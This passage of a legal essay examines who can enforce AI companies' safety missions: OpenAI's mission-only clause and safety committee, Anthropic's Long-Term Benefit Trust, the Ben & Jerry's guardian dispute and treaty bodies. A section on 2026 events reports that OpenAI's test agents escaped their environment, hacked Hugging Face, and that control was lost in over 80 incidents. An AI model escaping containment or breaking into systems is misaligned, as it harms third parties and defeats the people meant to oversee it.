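No court has settled this. The plain wording favors the stockholder, and if that reading is correct, an engineer with $5 million of shares could sue alone. The answer may also affect the safe harbor, which protects decisions that involve the balance. Directors would struggle to argue that the clause is part of the balance when they want the safe harbor and separate from it when an investor accuses them of ignoring her financial interests. If the safe harbor does not apply, they still have the business judgment rule,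 but that does not protect a director who knowingly disobeys the certificate.

Few investors would sue to reduce their own profits, so the clause is more likely to matter when an investor sues because the board delayed a lucrative model. The directors could then point out that they were not allowed to consider the investor's losses.

### The first year

The day after the agreement, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow the nonprofit's values. Some evidence has since come from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee had also caused other delays by asking for more information, and that he had met no pushback.

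This is the best evidence that the committee does something, but it is limited. In his quoted answers, Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, why, or whether this was before or after October 2025. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the same jury a less reassuring description, testifying that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the foundation's whole role. Still, he did not mention that the foundation can stop a release.

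Kolter's and Taylor's testimony both appear in an audit by Not For Private Gain (2026). Its five authors work for the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and the campaign had opposed the reorganisation from the start. They rated 20 commitments in September 2026:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation's power over directors; committee's power to halt releases |
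| Presumed compliant | 8 | Contract giving the committee its approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only clause; resources for the foundation; independence of directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the foundation; first annual report |

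The audit is fairer than one might expect from opponents, and it never states flatly that OpenAI broke a commitment. Its eight "presumed" ratings mean that outsiders had no way to check. The audit's doubt about the mission-only clause rests mainly on a series of safety incidents, which may suggest carelessness but do not prove that a director thought about stockholders' profits.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, had joined. That met the condition about six weeks early and made the audit out of date on this point. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, called the appointment "the bare minimum", suspected it was a publicity move, and judged that it was "never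 realistic" to expect OpenAI to put the mission ahead of profit under this structure. The criticism is fair about the numbers, because two directors cannot outvote nine. But Christiano knows the subject well, and he can ask questions, demand documents and, if necessary, sue.

OpenAI had added two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a business that is a large enough customer to be featured on OpenAI's website. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman personally holds more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI. A director should stay out of decisions that affect holdings like these, although the holdings do not prove disloyalty. A director who promises to ignore stockholders' interests can still have a personal interest in a supplier or customer.

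The company also promised to publish reports, at least once a year, demonstrating progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain found none in September 2026, and the foundation's home page did not show one at the start of October. It is unclear whether the company published one after the agreement's first anniversary at the end of October. An ordinary PBC only has to report every two years, and only to its stockholders, so this promise is one of the few that would give the public something new. The Economic Security Project reported that a coalition of critics has also asked Bonta to examine, before OpenAI lists its shares, whether the foundation's board is independent enough.

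### The missing word "safely"

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) treated OpenAI's new structure as a test of whether AI serves society or shareholders.

The deletion of "safely" has less legal effect than the headlines suggest, because directors must follow the mission in the certificate of incorporation, which a summary on a tax form does not amend. The memorandum also fixed the mission as the certificate then stated it, and Jennings's office described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Even without the word "safely", a director who ignored a serious risk of catastrophe could hardly claim to be benefiting humanity.

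The change could still matter as evidence. If directors had to explain why they accepted a risk, a lawyer would ask why OpenAI had stopped telling the tax authority that safety was part of its purpose.

### A test of the duty

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain called this the most significant test of the new arrangement, because OpenAI had to decide how to test the models, how closely to watch them and when to resume after earlier warning signs.

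Those are safety and security decisions under any interpretation, but employees seem to have made most of them, and the mission-only clause governs the board and the committee. The power to halt releases would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. The committee could have used its wider authority over how OpenAI develops models, but the public does not know whether anyone had told it about the earlier problems. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

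A fiduciary claim would therefore probably be about supervision. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. Such a failure counts as disloyalty, so a certificate of incorporation cannot exempt directors from damages for it.

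OpenAI's directors are in a better position than Blue Bell's, because they have a safety committee that has delayed models. They would risk liability if nobody told the committee about serious incidents, or if it heard about them and did nothing. A plaintiff would need internal records to prove either.

### California sues and Delaware investigates

Bonta's office announced an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

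Bonta alleged that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accused the company of stonewalling state investigations.

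"OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," Bonta wrote in a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This comes close to accusing directors of breaking the mission-only rule, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that the state could use against a company with no mission. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law deals with conduct, such as a factory emitting fumes, that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

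These laws are easier to use than a fiduciary duty. Bonta has to prove that OpenAI misled people, acted unfairly or endangered the public, but he does not have to prove what any director was thinking, overcome the business judgment rule or show that a decision was bad for humanity. A win would not settle whether the directors broke their duties to the mission.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would bring the penalty to $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. Any penalty on the foundation would come out of charitable funds, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do the public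 more good.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers' problems might be relevant to whether OpenAI acted unfairly, but they would not help a director accused of ignoring the mission, because OpenAI promised to follow a stricter rule than its competitors.

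Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. It is unclear whether Jennings is relying on consumer protection law, as Bonta mostly is, or on her authority over charities. If she is relying on her authority over charities, she could ask what the foundation's directors knew about the earlier incidents and what they did about them.

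## Purpose trusts and mission guardians: Anthropic and Ben and Jerry's

An attorney general can sue the directors of OpenAI's foundation because the foundation is a charity. Anthropic also has a mission guardian, a body that can override investors for the sake of the company's mission. This body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a purpose trust and not a charity, so who can sue its trustees depends mainly on whom the trust agreement names.

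### Trusts with nobody to enforce them

Common-law judges used to reject most purpose trusts. In 1945 Viscount Astor put almost all the shares in the company that owned *The Observer*, a British newspaper, into a trust. Its purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), an English judge held that this noncharitable trust was void because nobody could enforce it and its purposes were too vague. The bishop's trust in *Morice* had failed on much the same grounds.

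If nobody can sue the trustees, they effectively own the property. Judges still made a few small exceptions, mostly for graves and pets. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man left £50 a year for the care of his favourite black mare. The judge let the executor carry out the gift, and the people entitled to the rest of the estate could complain if he neglected the mare. They had a reason to watch him, but mainly to protect their own inheritance.

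Delaware's legislature answered the objection with section 3556 of the state's trust law, which allows a trust for a noncharitable purpose and lets the trust agreement name the people who may enforce it. Lord Astor's trust might well be valid there today if he named the newspaper's editors as enforcers. But the editors would still have to persuade a judge that the trustees had failed to promote good understanding between nations, and the statute does not make that any easier.

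A charitable trust must serve the public exclusively, and the attorney general enforces it. A purpose trust can combine public and private aims. The purpose of Anthropic's trust includes the financial interests of stockholders, so it probably could not have qualified as charitable. As a result, no public official is ordinarily responsible for suing the trustees.

### One share and four seats

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust has the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests a PBC's directors must weigh, including stockholders' financial interests. A trustee who disregarded profit entirely would depart from that purpose, whereas the directors of OpenAI's foundation serve only its mission.

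The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors but no share of the profits. In 2023 the trust could elect one director out of five. The number was to rise over time or as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. By the autumn of 2026 the trust could fill four of seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted that September.

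The trust controls four board seats, but one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the September certificate, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Finding a director for a company of this size may reasonably take about five months, but in that time the trustees gave up their majority, and their directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board.

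Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 came with another limit on the trust. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust chooses somebody for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, citing Reuters, reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and Dario Amodei's sister. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but exempts companies where one stockholder controls the board.

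The trust can therefore choose three of the seven directors freely, but it may need the approval of the committee or the employees for the fourth. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. One can defend the employee vote by pointing to the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, but employees who own shares in Anthropic are not neutral judges of a conflict between mission and profit.

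The seven co-founders control the other three seats through Class F stock, a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public's shares. The Class F share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, so investors will take longer to replace it.

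The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust could become more powerful as the founders leave. Anthropic has also planned for the share passing to someone who does not have to serve the mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions.

### The trustees

The trustees own no stock in Anthropic, so they have less of a financial conflict of interest than many directors, including the hypothetical chair whose $40 million depends on a release date. They serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones after consulting the company.

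Anthropic picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. By October 2026 only one of them remained, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer a trustee.

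Mowshowitz described the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees became known for AI safety research. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Choosing directors mostly requires judging people, which a former central banker may do well. But the trustees also have to notice when directors are mishandling a technical risk, and they would depend heavily on what others tell them to do so.

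*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trustees have a right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or if the expense would be clearly unreasonable. Morley and his co-authors were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped to design the trust, so they know the terms well but are not neutral about them.

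### A trustee's duty and a director's duty

Trustees and the directors they elect work towards the same stated purpose, but they owe different duties.

| | Trustee | Director elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what must they serve? | The trust's purpose | Anthropic and its stockholders, while balancing the three interests |
| What do they decide? | Whom to elect or remove | How Anthropic is run, including which models it releases |
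| Who can sue? | Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough | Anthropic or its stockholders, who need $2 million of stock for claims about balancing |
| What could a court order? | Compliance with the trust agreement, or a trustee's removal | A halt to a decision, and damages in rare cases |

The directors are not the trust's agents. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors elected by one class of stock owe loyalty to the corporation and all its stockholders, with no special duty to the class that elected them. A director who skips a safety test because she honestly believes it isn't worth the cost may disappoint the trustees without breaching any duty.

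Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who can say no at Anthropic when mission and profit conflict. Suppose its board votes to skip the $4 billion safety test from the earlier example. The trustees can ask for the testers' report and tell the directors that the decision is a mistake. They probably cannot order the test, because under Anthropic's listing documents they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

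The trustees could replace directors, but the new directors would also have to inform themselves and weigh the $4 billion. A new director who had promised the trustees to vote for the test whatever the evidence would be breaching her duty. The model might also be on sale before she took her seat. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

The trust may have stronger rights in unusual cases. loops found that the certificate requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), went further and described the trust as able to block important decisions. Notice gives the trustees time to object or replace directors, while a veto would let them stop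 a decision even if the directors disagreed.

Trustees may also owe a duty to the other stockholders. In *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), the Court of Chancery held that a controlling stockholder must not knowingly use its votes to harm the company. A judge might treat the trust as a controlling stockholder because it elects most of the board. Trustees who replaced directors to make Anthropic more careful would have a good defence, but they would risk liability if they set out to bankrupt it.

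### Who can take the trustees to court

Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement can be enforced by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient time. They do not specify the percentage or the length of time. Anthropic and these stockholders can ask a judge to make the trustees follow the agreement, but they cannot tell the trustees what to do.

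The fisherman in Ghana could buy $1,000 of Anthropic's shares and still be far from qualifying. The stockholders who do qualify have a mostly financial reason to watch the trustees, like the people who stood to inherit if the executor neglected the mare. They would have much more reason to complain if the trustees neglected profit than if they neglected humanity.

Anthropic's own right to sue the trustees is even odder, because the trustees elect most of the directors, who decide whether the company sues. If trustees became too friendly with management, the company would be the plaintiff least likely to object. Investors with a long-term interest in avoiding a catastrophe might object, as might founders who still own large stakes, but both would have to spend money on a lawsuit that might reduce the value of their shares.

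If somebody did sue, the easiest claims to prove would be about concrete failures. A judge could remove a trustee who took money from a rival developer in return for a vote, or order the trustees to fill a board seat they had left empty for years. It would be much harder to prove that the trustees chose directors who were bad for humanity, because the judge would have to decide what humanity needed and what those directors would do about it.

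The trust itself has a fairly good remedy if Anthropic refuses to seat a director the trust has validly elected. Under section 225 of Delaware's corporation law, a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds a seat on the board, and the court usually hears such cases quickly.

### Changing the trust without the trustees

The lawyers described three ways to make important changes to the trust:

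- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors agree. This route was open only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees, without the trustees.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to learn from experience and thought the stakes would rise. Neither the lawyers' account nor Anthropic's announcement gives the percentages. This is a serious gap, because 67% of the votes might be easy to assemble if a few large investors held most of the stock, while 95% might be almost impossible.

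The September 2026 certificate contains no provision for stockholders to override the trust, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. loops inferred from this that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished on 7 October. Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October.

The listing may also have changed who can use an override. If the override counts votes as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes for general matters, outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders, and the founders would need outside investors to reach a supermajority. If it counts shares owned, the founders' tenth of the company matters much less. This matters for the argument that investors keep the trustees moderate, because the trustees could have to worry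 about either outside investors or the executives they are supposed to supervise.

### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To reassure people who feared for the brand's left-wing politics, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep a board whose independent directors would choose their own successors. The agreement gave this board primary responsibility for the social mission, while Unilever took charge of finances and operations.

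Ben & Jerry's and Unilever kept most of their disagreements private until July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objection, that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Counterboycotts followed, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

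In June 2022 Unilever overrode the board by giving the licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories. The independent directors had a say over the mission, but Unilever owned the company and could sign the deal without them.

The board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. A parent company normally decides whether its subsidiary goes to court, so it was unclear whether the independent directors could sue in Ben & Jerry's name, particularly with Unilever as the defendant. They relied on their responsibility for the mission under the 2000 agreement. In August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to block the deal because the directors had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. The parties settled that December, so the judge never made a final ruling on the board's authority to sue.

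In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by stopping Ben & Jerry's from speaking out about Gaza. Unilever later removed the brand's chief executive. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest. Unilever has since spun off its whole ice cream business.

Anthropic's trust is in a stronger legal position than the Ben & Jerry's board was. It owns stock in its own name and elects directors who run the whole company, so it does not need to rely on a subsidiary's right to sue its parent. An agreement that gives a guardian responsibility for a mission should specify whether the guardian may sue, in whose name and at whose expense.

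### Can a guardian defeat its own mission?

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, treat this history as a warning in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). As Gioino reports their argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Mission guardians can impose large costs on investors, do not bear those costs themselves, and are hard to remove.
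2. So they may take drastic steps that investors would never accept.
3. Investors, executives and employees then fight back with powers that the guardians do not control.
4. The guardians lose, and the mission ends up worse off than if they had done nothing.

At Ben & Jerry's, the directors wanted to end sales in the territories, and the licensee ended up with the right to sell there permanently. At OpenAI, Sam Altman kept his job in 2023 while most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left. Fried told Gioino that these directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", though he said he wasn't calling them bad people.

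Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. Fried expects trustees to back off before investors use this power, since "they don't want to be thrown out". The trustees could still push the company in a safer direction, but not very far. He also thinks that even a well-designed guardian slows down a business that has to move fast, because the business has to get its agreement.

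Ben and Jerry's boycott probably did not cause all of the investors' claimed losses. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week after the 2021 announcement and by more than a fifth over six months. But part of that decline came in January 2022, at the end of the six months, when the shares fell sharply on news that Unilever had tried to buy GSK's consumer health business for £50 billion.

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have installed guardians of this kind, and Anthropic's has not yet faced a serious conflict. Their count could be disputed, because a separate company has held a special share in Reuters, now Thomson Reuters, since 1984. The share lets it outvote everyone else to protect the news agency's independence. This guardian may have lasted because its power is mainly useful against a hostile takeover and seldom costs investors anything.

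OpenAI is the more worrying example for supporters of guardians. If an investor override had existed there in 2023, the directors might never have dismissed Altman. OpenAI would then have avoided a damaging week, and the directors would have kept their seats and some influence. But Altman would still have been in charge, which was the outcome they were trying to prevent.

### A mission that investors can revoke

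The opposite view is that an investor override makes the mission revocable. If stockholders can dismiss the guardian when it costs them too much money, they have agreed to serve humanity only up to that cost. They may never need to use the power, because trustees who expect to lose a dispute will not start one. An outsider would then see the trust and the investors always agree, and could not tell whether the investors cared about the mission or the trustees had given up on it.

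At a $1.5 trillion company such as Anthropic, a safety test that costs $4 billion would reduce the company's value by less than 0.3%, and few investors would campaign to end the trust over it. They would have a much stronger reason to campaign if the trust's directors refused ever to release a model they considered catastrophic, and the refusal wiped out a third of the company's value, or $500 billion.

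So an override leaves the guardian fairly free in small disputes and restrains it most in large ones. That is awkward for Anthropic, which created the trust because of "the potential for extreme events" and wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business. Fried's moderate trustees would be useful in ordinary arguments about testing and security but least likely to stand firm in the extreme events the trust was designed for.

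However, directors can decide in an afternoon not to release a model, while gathering the supermajority of a listed company's stockholders needed for an override could take months. That delay might give other laboratories time to check the danger or a government time to act. The founders might also side with the trust, and nobody can outvote them on general matters.

There is also a good reason not to make a guardian permanent. Nobody outside Anthropic elected the trustees, and they choose their own successors. A future group could become careless or use its seats to help a government or a rival. Somebody has to be able to remove such trustees. Fried and Reiter's case for an override is strongest here, but it gives no reason for investors alone to hold that power. A public official or an independent enforcer with no money at stake could also remove trustees who abused their position, and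 would have less reason than investors to remove them for doing their job.

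## Duties to member states and to mankind in international bodies

Several governments could build AGI together instead of supervising a company that belongs to founders and investors. Suppose six states, including France and Canada, each invest $50 billion in a joint project and appoint one director each. A new model is ready. The French government tells its director to vote for immediate release, because French companies already have plans for the model. Most of the other governments want to wait six months so that their own companies can catch up. The project itself would earn most by waiting three months, until a large customer's contract begins. A year of safety testing might be best for everyone else in the world.

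The French director could therefore cast four different votes, depending on whether she serves France, the member states together, the project or mankind. Whom she must legally serve depends largely on whether the six states set up a company or a treaty organisation. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal for a partnership of middle powers, cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. CERN is a treaty organisation, while Airbus is a listed company whose shareholders include France, Germany and Spain.

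### A company that states own

In a company, lawyers would call the French director a nominee director, because one shareholder put her on the board to look after its interests. She would still have to vote for what she thinks is best for the company. Delaware's courts have taken the same view of directors elected by one class of stock, such as those Anthropic's trust chooses.

A leading decision is *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1990), from the Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand. A bank had appointed two directors of a New Zealand deposit-taking company. The company failed, and a trustee for the depositors sued both directors and the bank for negligence. The judges held that the two directors were not the bank's agents when they ran the company, so the bank was not liable for their mistakes and the directors could not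 take its orders. The law firm Conyers (2022) reads the decision as requiring nominee directors to ignore the interests and wishes of whoever appointed them.

So France could not lawfully dictate its director's vote, but it would not ordinarily be liable for a bad one. It could lose that protection if it controlled her decisions. In *Central Bank of Ecuador v Conticorp* (2015), a Bahamian case, a director of an investment fund did whatever the people behind the fund told him. The Privy Council held that he had breached his duties and that they were liable for dishonestly assisting him. CMS's *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders* quotes a test set out in the 1960s by Lord Denning, an English judge, under which a shareholder may nominate a director as long as he is "left free to exercise his best judgment" for the company. The Privy Council added that a nominee may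 not surrender his discretion "however paltry the amount he may be paid", as quoted in Mondaq's *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others*.

Some lawyers think the strict version of this rule ignores why shareholders nominate directors. Koh (2007), in *The Nominee Director's Tangled Lot*, points out that Lord Denning first described the nominee's "impossible position" in a dispute over mistreatment of minority shareholders, not in a claim against a director. In a later case, two other judges seemed willing to let a company relax the rule for its own benefit. In *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), an English appeal judge accepted that a nominee may take the appointer's interests into account if he genuinely believes this is best for the company.

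That is probably the most workable rule for a joint AGI project. The French director could tell her colleagues what France wants, and even vote for it if she thinks that keeping France in the project matters more than three months' revenue. She could not vote for immediate release simply because the French government told her to. A Singaporean nominee director made that mistake when he sent the investor that had nominated him part of the proceeds from the sale of a New Zealand food business. As Koh recounts, he seems to have sincerely believed the investor had a right to the money, but the judges still found that he had put the investor first.

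A member state would also have a fairly familiar way to enforce these duties, because it would be a shareholder. Canada could bring a derivative suit, and in England it could also complain that the majority was running the company unfairly. In *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1959), a co-operative society owned most of a textile company and let its business wither. The society's nominees on the board did nothing to protect the company, and the House of Lords ordered the society to buy the minority's shares at a fair price. This remedy might suit Canada less well than it suited a textile investor, because Canada would get its $50 billion back, perhaps with a profit, but lose its say over AGI.

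These rules do not make the French director a fiduciary for mankind. The states would have to write a purpose of benefiting mankind into the company's constitution, as a charity or a PBC does, and they would then face the same difficulties over vagueness and standing. Having governments as shareholders would not by itself give an outsider the right to sue.

### Officials who may not take orders

A treaty organisation usually has a governing body of state representatives and a staff who must be independent of them. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and makes them "responsible only to the Organization". Member states promise not to try to influence them. CERN's founding treaty has a similar rule for its director-general and staff, but its council delegates represent their governments.

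If the six states copied CERN, the French member of the governing council could openly vote for France's interests. But the scientist in charge of the laboratory would have to put the organisation first, even if she were French and hoped to work for the French government afterwards.

The executive directors of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) fall somewhere between these two roles. They run the institutions' general business, approve loans and are paid by the institutions, but they are chosen by particular countries or groups of countries. Under the World Bank's founding treaty, its president, officers and staff "owe their duty entirely to the Bank". That provision does not mention the executive directors, and the IMF's treaty is similar.

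In practice, governments tell many directors how to vote. US laws require the Treasury to instruct the American directors, for example to oppose most loans to governments that grossly violate human rights. A director's vote still counts if she defies her instructions, but her government is unlikely to support her for another term. At the IMF, a director elected by several countries must cast all their votes as a block. If five of them want a loan and four oppose it, she cannot split the votes, so she has to make some judgment of her own.

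One reasonable argument for letting governments instruct the directors of an AGI project is that French voters can dismiss a government that makes reckless decisions about AI, but have no power over an independent official. Independent directors might serve people outside the member states better, however, because no director instructed by one of six member states would be responsible for considering the interests of a fisherman in Ghana.

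Rules on independence also do not always protect an official from a powerful member state. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The member states voted to dismiss him with three years of his term left. The following year the tribunal that heard the organisation's employment disputes ruled the dismissal unlawful, because an official whom governments can remove at will is not independent. It awarded him damages, but his successor already had the job. Similarly, a director of an AGI laboratory who was dismissed for refusing to release a model could win her case long after someone else had released it.

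### Who can take the organisation to court

Member states can enforce the founding treaty mainly through whatever procedure it contains, and some of these procedures are quite weak. If a country disputes what the World Bank's treaty requires, the executive directors decide, and the country can appeal only to the Bank's board of governors. CERN's treaty is stronger in one respect, because it sends unresolved disputes between members to the International Court of Justice. But only states can be parties to cases there, so under a similar clause Canada could sue France but not the project or its directors.

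States have had some success with precise rules. In 1959 the members of the new UN shipping agency elected a safety committee that had to include the eight "largest ship-owning nations". They left out Liberia and Panama, which had large fleets on paper because foreign owners registered ships there. The agency asked the ICJ for an opinion, and the court advised in 1960 that the members had not followed the treaty. The agency then replaced the committee. The judges could settle the matter by looking at registered tonnage, but they would have found it much harder to decide whether the committee had neglected the safety of sailors.

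Outsiders who try to sue the organisation usually face its immunity from national courts. The main justification for this immunity is that the host country could otherwise control the organisation through its courts. Without immunity, if the AGI project were based in Paris, a French court could order it to release a model that the other five members wanted to hold back.

Budha Ismail Jam, a fisherman from Gujarat in India, and his neighbours tested this immunity in the United States by suing the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, over its $450 million loan for a coal-fired power plant. They alleged that the plant had polluted the air and water and harmed fishing and farming. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one that international organisations have only the same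 immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued in US courts over some commercial activities.

Despite the victory, Jam did not get a trial. The lower courts then held that his case was essentially about how the plant operated in India, not commercial activity in the United States, so the IFC was still immune. The Supreme Court had also noted that a founding treaty can give an organisation broader immunity than the American statute does. States could therefore use a treaty to protect a joint AGI developer from every national court, which would leave the fisherman in Ghana worse off than if a private company had harmed him.

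He might try to sue the member states instead. Creditors of the International Tin Council tried this after the council, an organisation of 22 states and the European Economic Community, ran out of money in 1985 while propping up the price of tin. It owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the council was a legal person separate from its members, so the members did not have to pay its debts. The judges also would not enforce the council's treaty, because Parliament had not made it part of British law. The members eventually settled for £182.5 million, well short of what the creditors said they had lost.

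Immunity and separate personality together are particularly bad for outsiders. A company's shareholders, like an international body's member states, are not usually liable for its debts, but people the company harms can at least sue it.

### Acting for mankind on the seabed

Legal theories of states as trustees of humanity have not created a duty enforceable in court, but one treaty puts an institution in charge of property on everybody's behalf. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) treats the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, as "the common heritage of mankind". Under article 137, the rights to these minerals belong to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Another article requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard for developing countries.

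This is much closer to a legal duty to humanity than the sentence in OpenAI's Charter. States agreed to it in a binding treaty, defined the property it covers, and created an institution to look after that property and a court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The Authority has issued 31 contracts to explore for minerals, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

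Most of the people who make the Authority's decisions still represent governments. The convention forbids the secretary-general and the staff to take instructions from any government or to have a financial interest in seabed mining. It has no such rule for the state delegates in the Authority's assembly and council, so a delegate whose country sponsors a mining company can vote on the rules for mining.

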